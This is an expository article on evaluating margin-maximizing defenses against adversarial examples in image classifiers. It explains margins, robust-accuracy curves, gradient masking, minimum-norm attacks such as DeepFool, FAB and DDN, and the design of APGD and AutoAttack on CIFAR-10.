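# How margin-maximizing defenses against adversarial examples held up under stronger attacks

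## Margins, perturbations and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The standard cases are photographs. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) shows a picture of a panda that a network labels "bucket" after a small change to its pixels.

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. A small change to an image can change the predicted class only if the image is close to the edge of its region, so margin-maximizing defenses train the network to keep images far from that edge. It is hard to check whether they succeed, because nobody can compute the distance exactly for a deep network of realistic size. Most published distances are estimates from attacks, and a better attack can lower them.

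### The size of a perturbation

A network classifies an image by giving each class a score, called a logit, and choosing the class with the highest score. A perturbation δ is what the attacker adds to the image x. Most papers in this literature measure the size of δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of δ allowed under the chosen norm.

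Most of the relevant results concern CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values, each a brightness level from 0 to 255. Networks usually receive these values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ therefore lets the attacker move all 3,072 values at once, each up or down by at most 8 levels. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, trace such budgets to the 8-bit color channels but could find no stated reason for the particular sizes.

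The two norms allow quite different attacks. Moving all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses for the same photographs. Changing one color value by half its range uses the whole ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, list the inequalities that connect the norms. For CIFAR-10, they imply that an image's distance to the edge in ℓ2 is between 1 and about 55 times its distance in ℓ∞. This range is so wide that a robustness figure is nearly useless unless its norm is stated.

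### Two quantities called margin

The input margin of an image x, or simply its margin, is the distance to the nearest point where the classifier's answer becomes wrong:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖, over all δ for which the classifier gets x + δ wrong.

If the classifier misclassifies x, δ = 0 is enough, so d(x) = 0. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the true class ties with the highest-scoring other class, so for a correctly classified image d(x) is the distance to that boundary.

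The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so it is positive when the classifier is right. But it is a difference between outputs, and Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) warn in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that a larger logit margin need not mean a larger input margin.

A network's logit margin can grow without the network becoming any harder to fool. If three classes have logits 3, 1 and 0.5, and the first class is the true one, the logit margin is 2. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 multiplies every logit by 10, so the margin becomes 20, and the probability the network assigns to the true class rises from about 82% to about 99.9999998%. The same class still comes first at every possible input, so the decision boundary and the distance to it, d(x), do not change.

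In a linear classifier with two classes, dividing by the slope turns a gap between outputs into a distance between inputs. Göpfert and colleagues write the ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, and for ℓ∞ they divide by the sum of the absolute weights instead. Multiplying w and b by 10 leaves both distances unchanged because the factor cancels. A deep network has no single slope to divide by, which causes problems for several of the defenses.

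In robust networks, the input margin and the logit margin tend to rank images alike. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, estimated input margins for 19 CIFAR-10 models with a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when rankings agree and near 0 when they are unrelated. For 17 models, τ was between 0.68 and 0.82. The exceptions were the models of Ding and colleagues, at 0.28, and Xu and colleagues, at 0.43. Both were trained with methods that target the input margin directly, so the logit margin is least reliable as a substitute for the input margin on the kind of model where it would be most useful. A τ of 0.28 means that the logit margin puts about 64% of image pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

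### From margins to robust accuracy

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget ε. These are exactly the images whose margin d(x) is larger than ε. At ε = 0, robust accuracy is ordinary, or clean, accuracy. Plotting robust accuracy against ε shows how the margins are distributed.

The area under that curve is the mean margin, with misclassified images counted as having zero margin. Each of the n images adds 1/n to the curve's height from ε = 0 to ε = d(x), so it contributes d(x)/n to the area, and these contributions sum to the mean.

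Suppose classifier A has five test images with ℓ∞ margins of 0, 2, 6, 10 and 12 brightness levels. Its robust accuracy is 80% for budgets below 2, 60% from there to 6, 40% to 10, 20% to 12, and zero from then on. The area is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 6 levels. The mean of the five margins is 30/5, also 6. Here it is beside two other imaginary classifiers:

| Classifier | Margins (levels) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8 levels | Mean margin |
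|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 6, 10, 12 | 80% | 40% | 6.0 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 34 | 80% | 20% | 8.0 |
| C | 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 | 60% | 60% | 5.4 |

B has the largest mean margin and C the smallest, but the order is reversed for robust accuracy at 8 levels. B's mean is high because of a single image with a very large margin. C fails on two of the five images, and its margins on the other three are just over 8 levels, so its robust accuracy would be zero at 9 levels.

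The ranking of real networks can also change with the perturbation budget. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks and found that adversarial training, the standard defense, kept 62% accuracy at a budget of 1 level, while a method that trains on a provable worst-case loss kept 57%. At 8 levels, adversarial training kept 8% and the other method kept 27%. They also found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

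The mean margin can also mislead. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an infinite margin on every cat, so its mean margin is infinite. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* for classifiers that take a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. They also found that the training methods with the best average radii had improved on easy images and become worse on hard ones. A larger mean margin is therefore evidence of progress only when read alongside the curve it came from.

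### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack finds a perturbation δ, which shows that d(x) ≤ ‖δ‖. A failed attack shows nothing about d(x), because the search may have missed an adversarial perturbation. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while the attacker needs only one that does.

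Certificates approach from the other side. A certified radius is a distance within which a proof rules out any change of answer, so it can never exceed the margin:

certified radius ≤ d(x) ≤ size of any successful perturbation.

Over a whole test set, too, certified accuracy is at most robust accuracy, which is at most accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy can be far below accuracy under attack. In *CTBENCH* (2024), an adversarially trained network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept 98.95% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1, but the verifier could certify almost none of it. On this evidence, the network's true robust accuracy could be nearly anything up to 98.95%. A network from a certified training method scored 98.58% under attack and 98.52% certified, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a tenth of a point.

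Exact methods can measure how far good attacks are from finding the smallest adversarial perturbation, but only on small networks, and the results may not carry over to large ones. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the smallest perturbation was in many instances 30% or 40% smaller than the best one from an iterative attack. A verifier in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) improved on a well-known minimum-norm attack for 85.2% of instances, but by a median of only 6%. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found that a fixed-budget attack is far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the true margin is close to ε. This is a concern when testing a model like C above, because many of its images have margins close to ε.

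### Adversarial training, the baseline

Every margin-maximizing defense has to beat adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images that an attack finds within a fixed budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems. With network weights θ, loss L and true class y:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

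The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples the attack finds. The attack used was projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget, takes a step that raises the loss, moves any value outside the budget back to the limit, and repeats. Training on CIFAR-10 used seven steps of 2 levels each, with a budget of 8.

Their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% for the same architecture with normal training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The weights were the same each time, so the lowest figure is the tightest upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. Ding and colleagues trained a similar model and measured it at more perturbation budgets: 67.7% at 4 levels, 46.5% at 8, 26.6% at 12, 12.3% at 16 and 0.2% at 32. The area under that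 curve gives a mean margin of roughly 8 levels.

Those numbers are out of date, but adversarial training is still the leading defense. Among the adversarially trained models that Ngnawé and colleagues examined, one from 2023 had 92.2% clean accuracy and 67.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on RobustBench for this setting, all scored with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. New defenses, such as the one in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), are still compared with adversarial training and still lose some clean accuracy.

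The main complaint about adversarial training is that it uses a fixed perturbation budget, ε. Ding and colleagues showed that adversarial training raises a lower bound on an image's margin when ε is smaller than that margin, but only an upper bound when ε is larger, in which case the margin itself may shrink.

### Gradient masking

PGD and most other strong attacks choose their steps using the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each pixel. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are misleading or uninformative even though adversarial examples exist nearby. For example, multiplying the earlier logits of 3, 1 and 0.5 by 100 reduces the probabilities of the wrong classes to about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, is then exactly zero,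 so PGD has no direction to step in. Measured robust accuracy can therefore rise even though every input is still the same distance from the decision boundary. An attack that directly reduces the logit margin does not have this problem.

Masking can also distort the results of methods that never run an attack. The CLEVER score was meant to estimate a lower bound on the margin from gradients sampled around an image. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, replied that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave the counterexample of a fragile network with a function in front of it that rounds pixel values. That function is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are zero and the CLEVER score wrongly indicates high robustness.

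Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially, while adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. They also listed symptoms of masked gradients, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and random search that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) calls the amount by which an attack understates a model's true error "obscurity".

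### Ways of enlarging margins

Because d(x) is impractical to compute exactly, each margin-maximizing defense uses a substitute. Some losses use the linear margin estimate, the logit margin divided by the norm of its gradient at the input. Others pull the network's internal features toward a center for each class and keep the centers apart, in the hope that distance between features carries over to distance between images. Another approach samples points on the decision boundary and pushes the boundary away from the training images there. Max-Margin Adversarial training, by Ding and colleagues, looks for the shortest successful perturbation of each image and trains on the result. Weighting schemes keep ordinary adversarial training but give more weight to images with small estimated margins. Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, by Xu and colleagues, follows the gradient of a softened margin and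 prioritizes the smallest margins. Certified methods, such as *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), enlarge a radius within which the prediction provably stays the same.

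## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

The length of the shortest perturbation that a minimum-norm attack finds for an image is an upper bound on the image's margin d(x). Because the result is a distance, one run per image is enough to estimate robust accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each budget. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) timed PGD and their minimum-norm attack, FAB, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A hundred restarts of PGD at five budgets took 31,900 seconds, and a hundred restarts of FAB took 12,093 seconds.

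### The linear case

Most of these attacks build on the two-class linear classifier, where the logit margin divided by the slope is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The slope is computed from w, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. A perturbation δ changes the logit margin by w·δ, and the smallest δ that brings the margin to zero depends on the norm used to measure it.

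Take an "image" of only two pixels, with w = (3, 4) and a logit margin of 2. In ℓ2, the best direction is straight against w, and each unit of length then lowers the logit margin by √(3² + 4²) = 5. The distance to the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4, and the perturbation is (−0.24, −0.32). In ℓ∞ the attacker can move both pixels by the full amount, so each unit lowers the logit margin by 3 + 4 = 7. The distance is 2/7, or about 0.286, with both pixels going down by that much. In general, for an ℓp norm:

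distance = logit margin / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm in the denominator is the dual norm.

With more classes, the attacker repeats this calculation for every rival class and keeps the smallest result. The class with the nearest boundary isn't always the one with the second-highest logit. If another class's logit is 3 below the true class's but the weight difference is (6, 8), its boundary is only 3/10 = 0.3 away in ℓ2.

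In a deep network, the gradient of the logit margin replaces w, and the formula gives only the linear margin estimate. The attacks below differ mainly in how they correct this estimate.

### DeepFool and FAB: stepping onto a linearized boundary

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), repeats the linear calculation until the class changes. At each step, it computes the gradient of each logit difference at the current point, treats the classifier as linear, and moves to the nearest of the resulting boundaries. It usually needs fewer than three steps. The final perturbation is the sum of the steps, scaled up by 2% so that it crosses the boundary.

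Each step is the shortest one from the current point, which after the first step is no longer the original image, so the total perturbation may not be the smallest. Suppose the two-pixel classifier is curved. After the first step of (−0.24, −0.32), the logit margin is 0.5 instead of zero, and its gradient is now (5, 0). DeepFool takes a second step of (−0.1, 0) and ends at (−0.34, −0.32), a length of 0.467. But the linearized boundary at that stage contains every point where the first pixel has decreased by 0.34. The closest of those to the original image is (−0.34, 0), a length of 0.34. DeepFool misses it because it stops at the first misclassified point it reaches. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the search is greedy and need not find the minimum.

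FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack of Croce and Hein, uses both points. It projects the current point and the original image onto the linearized boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. The weight on the original image's projection is

α = (current point's distance to the linearized boundary) / (that distance + the original image's distance to it),

with a cap of 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The cap is there because the linearization is reliable only near the current point. In the example, α would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.34) = 0.23, so the cap applies and FAB moves to (−0.34, −0.288). Its length is 0.446 instead of 0.467 (ignoring a 5% overshoot that FAB adds to help it across the boundary).

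Each time FAB finds a misclassified point, it records the distance to the original image, moves a tenth of the way back toward that image and continues searching, so it keeps crossing the boundary closer to the original. It ends with a short search along the line between the original image and the best adversarial example. It can also restart from random points at half the best distance so far.

The two attacks also handle the limits on pixel values differently. If the first pixel of the linear example starts at 0.1, it cannot decrease by 0.24. DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards, which gives the perturbation (−0.1, −0.32) and leaves a logit margin of 0.42. FAB finds the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary within the limits, (−0.1, −0.425).

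FAB divides the logit margin by its gradient, so gradient masking from very large logits does not affect it. On a CIFAR-10 network with such logits, Croce and Hein measured 90.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 0.3% under FAB.

Other kinds of masking defeat FAB completely. A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its outputs change abruptly and the gradient at one point predicts little about nearby points. Croce and Hein (2020) tested such a network in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the paper that made FAB one of the four parts of AutoAttack. FAB found no adversarial examples within the budget, leaving accuracy at 79.28%. A random-search attack that uses no gradients reduced accuracy to 20.44%.

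### One rival class at a time

The basic, untargeted form of FAB moves at each step toward whichever rival class appears nearest. In the targeted version, one rival class is chosen in advance and the attack projects only onto the boundary with that class, although any misclassification still counts as a success. Croce and Hein proposed this version to save computation, since it needs the gradient of only one logit difference at each step. Untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every logit, which takes a great deal of computation on ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes.

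Targeted FAB was also the stronger attack on color photographs. In the 2020 comparison by Croce and Hein, it gave a lower robust accuracy on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models, tied on two and did worse on one. The difference was usually less than a percentage point, but it was largest on the model of Ding and colleagues, where robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.18% to 42.47%.

This is probably because the boundary that linear estimates rank as nearest often isn't the nearest. Suppose the estimates put rival class A at 0.3 and rival class B at 0.4, while the true distances are 0.5 and 0.42. Untargeted FAB moves toward A and may well finish at 0.5. Separate runs against A and B find both distances, and the attacker keeps the smaller one, 0.42. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had already described untargeted attacks as a substitute for trying every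 target that needs less computation but is "often less accurate".

The comparison was slightly uneven because the untargeted attack had five restarts and the targeted attack had nine runs, one for each rival class. But the extra runs cannot fully explain the difference, because the targeted attack did worse on eight of nine MNIST models with the same five restarts and nine runs. Random starting points may matter more on MNIST than the choice of rival class.

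### Carlini-Wagner, DDN and FMN: trading length against misclassification

The attack by Carlini and Wagner does not project onto anything. It turns the requirement of misclassification into a penalty and minimizes the penalty and the length together. For a target class t and logits z, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the ℓ2 version as:

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( largest other logit − z_t , 0 ),

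with the logits taken at x + δ. The penalty disappears once the target class is ahead. Everything then depends on the weight c. In the linear example with w = (3, 4), c = 0.1 is too small: the minimum is at a length of 0.25, where the logit margin is still 0.75. Any c of 0.16 or more puts the minimum exactly on the boundary, at 0.4. Nobody knows the right value for a real network, and it differs between images, so the attack solves the whole problem again for a series of values of c. If c is too small the attack fails, and if it is far too large the length hardly counts and the steps can overshoot the boundary. An attacker who economizes on the search gets a perturbation that is longer than necessary.

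The ℓ∞ version needs a threshold τ on the changes, because the norm penalizes only the largest one. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), the attack lowers τ until it can no longer find a solution.

DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) avoids the search for c by using the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction and setting its length separately. After each step, it rescales the perturbation to the current length. If the result fools the network, DDN reduces the length by a small percentage, and if not, it increases it. In the linear example, with changes of 5% and a start at 0.5 in the right direction, the length falls to 0.475, 0.451, 0.429, 0.407 and 0.387. The last of these fails to fool the network, so the length rises to 0.406 and then stays close to the true distance of 0.4. The direction can cause a larger error, because DDN can settle on a part of the boundary that is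 not the nearest one. DDN also works only in ℓ2.

FMN, the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, applies a similar idea to ℓ∞, ℓ2 and two norms that favor changing few pixels. It remembers the best perturbation so far, shrinks the allowed radius toward that length after a success, and expands it after a failure (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*). Like DDN, it follows local gradients and can end up at a part of the boundary that isn't the closest to the image. It also sometimes fails to reach the boundary. On one network with a certified defense, the original FMN code found no ℓ2 adversarial example of any size for about 8% of the images.

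### How far the attacks disagree

That last figure comes from Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, the largest comparison of these attacks. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack ran with its default settings and at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. The benchmark recorded the shortest successful perturbation each attack found, even if the attack returned a longer one.

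For each image, the smallest perturbation from any attack serves as the best available estimate of the margin. The benchmark then scores an attack by comparing areas under robust-accuracy curves:

optimality = (a·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a·ε₀ − area under the pooled curve).

Here a is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the pooled curve reaches zero, and both areas stop at ε₀. For the imaginary classifier A, with margins of 0, 2, 6, 10 and 12 levels, a·ε₀ is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 and the pooled area is 6. If a weak attack finds 0, 3, 9, 10 and 18, its area is 6.8, because the 18 counts only as 12. Its optimality is then (9.6 − 6.8)/(9.6 − 6) = 2.8/3.6, or 78%.

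These are the ℓ2 results of Cinà and colleagues on CIFAR-10, in percent. The results for DeepFool, FAB and FMN come from the original code, and those for the other two attacks come from the best library version.

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FAB | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.2 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| Certified defense | 58.0 | 60.3 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 74.7 |
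| Adversarial training, 2019 | 27.1 | 95.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 93.9 |
| Adversarial training, 2023 | 50.0 | 95.5 | 96.6 | 93.6 | 96.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 1.2 | 79.0 | 83.2 | 1.4 | 83.7 |

DeepFool is far behind the other four attacks on every network, and it does worse on the two adversarially trained networks than on the undefended one. The other four perform similarly on ordinary networks but differ more on the certified one. FAB eventually fooled the k-winners-take-all network on 93.6% of the images but scored only 1.4% because its perturbations were very large. A high success rate with no limit on perturbation size shows that an attack's code runs, but not that the attack finds small perturbations.

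An attack's strength also depends on its implementation. On the 2019 adversarially trained network, Carlini-Wagner scored 95.2% in one software library and 44.8% in another. DDN had the best average in ℓ2, but it tied for first on CIFAR-10 with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step sizes. The benchmark ran this version at a series of budgets to narrow down the smallest one that worked. In ℓ∞, this kind of attack beat every minimum-norm attack. The designers of DDN and FMN are among the benchmark's authors, although the benchmark applied the same rules to every attack.

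Croce and Hein had measured DeepFool's overestimate more directly in 2019, in points of robust accuracy. They ran several attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each, giving 30 cases per norm. In ℓ2, accuracy under DeepFool was on average 20.7 points higher than under the best attack, and 91.4 points higher in the worst case. The average and worst-case gaps were 9.7 and 65.4 points for Carlini-Wagner, and 0.1 and 1.6 points for FAB with a hundred restarts. FAB is their own attack, and DeepFool makes only one attempt, but even with ten restarts FAB was on average within a point of the best result. In ℓ∞, accuracy under DeepFool was on average 14.6 points higher than under the best attack.

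By 2026 the strongest methods differed much less. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust models on 1,000 images each, using a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks that includes DDN and FMN but not DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner or FAB. They used 17 of the models to choose combinations of attacks and the other 13 to check them. With 12,000 passes per image, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. On a score almost identical to AttackBench's, AutoAttack got between 93.7% and 99.99% in ℓ2, and the combination got between 98.4% and 99.95%. The test favors the combination somewhat, because the reference for the score comes from the same pool of attacks and AutoAttack's curve is interpolated between ten budgets.

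In ℓ2, the combination used 4,700 of its 12,000 passes for runs against particular rival classes and none for DDN, the winner of the earlier benchmark. In ℓ∞, it used 8,700 passes for random restarts. Restarting from another point, or targeting another rival class, evidently finds shorter perturbations that one long run misses.

### Reading a margin histogram and a robustness curve

A margin histogram shows how many test images have an estimated margin in each interval. The fraction of images to the right of ε is the robust accuracy at ε, so the robustness curve falls steeply where the histogram has a tall bar and is flat where the histogram is empty. If there is a tall bar just beyond the training budget, as there is for classifier C, the curve drops sharply there.

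Each margin in the histogram is an upper bound, so a stronger attack can only move images to the left. A long tail of very large margins may consist of robust images or of images on which the attack missed a smaller perturbation. Running a different attack on just those images takes little compute and can help show which they are. Leaving out images on which the attack failed makes the network look weaker than the attack's results suggest, and counting their margins as infinite makes the mean infinite. With no limit on perturbation size, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so a curve of accuracy against perturbation size that levels off above zero suggests that the attack is broken.

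Readers can't see any of this if evaluators publish only a mean or a median. The weak attack on classifier A gives a median margin of 9 levels instead of 6 and a mean of 8 instead of 6. Robust accuracy at 8 levels appears to be 60% but is really 40%. Readers also can't see changes of rank between budgets, like those that Risse and colleagues saw. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking as the budget changed.

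A weak attack tends to overestimate margins by a larger proportion on defended networks than on undefended ones. This distorts comparisons between them, which an equal proportional error would not do. Suppose two networks both have a median margin of 6 levels, and the attack overestimates it by 10% on the undefended network and by 50% on the defended one. The published medians would be 6.6 and 9, so the defended network's margin would appear 36% larger even though the two are equal.

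Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw something similar in 2015, when DeepFool was itself the stronger attack. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial examples from the single-step fast gradient sign method, then measured its robustness with both attacks. The single-step method overstated the benefit of the training and missed a loss of robustness after the first round that DeepFool detected.

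In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used only DeepFool to track the average margins of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images during training. They found that the decision boundary moves closer to the images during standard training, and that adversarial training largely prevents this. Results from stronger attacks agree with the second finding. However, they took DeepFool's perturbation to be the margin itself, and in AttackBench DeepFool came much closer to the smallest known perturbations on the undefended network than on the adversarially trained ones, so the true gap in margins between the two kinds of training is probably narrower than the one they plotted.

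## Fixed-budget attacks, AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

A fixed-budget attack has an easier task than a minimum-norm attack because it only has to find some misclassified point within the perturbation budget ε, not the closest one. Most published robustness figures come from fixed-budget attacks, usually PGD. PGD requires a step size and a loss function, and a bad choice of either makes a network look more robust than it is.

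### The step size

In ℓ∞, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. Suppose the loss is highest when one value has risen by 5 levels, and the step is 2 levels. The increase goes from 0 to 2 to 4, then alternates between 6 and 4 until the attack ends. A step of 0.1 levels would reach 5 but take 50 iterations. Such short steps also tend to lead to the nearest peak of the loss, even if a higher one exists elsewhere within the perturbation limit.

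Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven step sizes. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did not give better final results. Running many iterations is therefore weak evidence that an attack was strong. The best step size also varied between networks, so a value that works well on one defense may fail on another.

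The replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of 2ε, which can carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, and shortens its steps when they stop making progress. The user chooses only the number of iterations. Each move combines 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move, which gives the attack some momentum.

The attack reviews its step size at checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

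1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

At iteration 22, the first condition leaves the step size unchanged only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second condition catches loops. An attack that repeatedly raises the loss for four steps and lowers it on the fifth meets the first condition, because 80% of its steps raise the loss, but it may be cycling through the same points.

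After halving the step size, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because short steps search only a small area and the area around that point is the most promising. With ε at 8 levels, the step size starts at 16 levels and falls to a sixteenth of a level if APGD halves it at all eight checkpoints.

### Three loss functions

Write z_y for the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on for the logits in decreasing order. These are the three losses that an attacker might try to maximize:

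cross-entropy = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Carlini-Wagner = −z_y + max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Attacks usually maximize cross-entropy because networks are trained on it. But very large logits make its gradient vanish, and it measures the network's confidence in the true class rather than whether the network's answer is correct. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.30 at one point and about 0.078 to each of the other nine. The answer is correct, and the cross-entropy is 1.20. At another point, the true class gets 0.45 and one other class gets 0.50. The answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy therefore ranks the first point higher, even though only the second is misclassified.

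The Carlini-Wagner loss is the negative of the logit margin, so it is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. It still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

They designed the third loss, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), to remove this dependence. If every logit z becomes a·z + b, with a positive, then b cancels within each difference, and a cancels because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The example from earlier, with logits of 3, 1 and 0.5 and the first class as the true one, shows the effect:

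| Logits | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0.5 | 0.197 | −2 | −0.8 |
| 8, 6, 5.5 (5 added) | 0.197 | −2 | −0.8 |
| 30, 10, 5 (multiplied by 10) | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.8 |

All three rows describe the same decisions, and only DLR has the same value in each.

The denominator uses the third-largest logit because the second-largest would make the loss useless. For a correctly classified image, the top of the fraction is z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎, so dividing by the same quantity would give −1 everywhere and leave no gradient to follow. The targeted version, which pushes toward a chosen class t, has the same problem if t is in third place. It therefore uses an average of the third and fourth logits:

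targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 ).

Croce and Hein compared the losses and step-size rules on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, with 100 iterations and five restarts each. The figures below are average robust accuracies in percent, so lower means a stronger attack. The fixed-step column shows the PGD variant that was most often the best, which uses momentum and a step of ε/4.

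| Loss | PGD with a fixed step | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to Carlini-Wagner or DLR lowered average robust accuracy by 4 to 5.5 points, while changing the step-size rule lowered it by 1 to 2. Carlini-Wagner and DLR had similar averages, but on individual models Carlini-Wagner was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference for models trained for ℓ2 robustness.

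Fixed-step PGD beat APGD mainly on models where the best fixed step size was 2ε, which is extreme. Steps that large make PGD behave more like a random search, and Croce and Hein suspect that the defenses used in those models had made the gradient unhelpful.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

No single attack in that comparison was reliable everywhere, so AutoAttack runs four different ones with fixed settings:

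| Part | Method | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Raises the cross-entropy loss, with no particular target | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Raises the targeted DLR loss | 9 runs of 100 iterations, one per rival class |
| Targeted FAB | Searches for the shortest perturbation | 9 runs of 100 iterations, one per rival class |
| Square Attack | Random search without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

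On CIFAR-10, the nine target classes are all the incorrect classes. On datasets with more classes, they are the nine incorrect classes with the highest logits at the original image. Targeting one class at a time helps DLR even more than it helps FAB. The targeted DLR attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models that classify color photographs, in one case by 12.5 percentage points.

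Square Attack uses only the network's output scores and never computes a gradient, so masked gradients cannot make it fail. It changes a randomly placed square of the image within the budget and keeps the change if the new scores are closer to a misclassification. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. Square Attack is usually weaker than the gradient-based attacks on color photographs, but it was the strongest or joint strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested.

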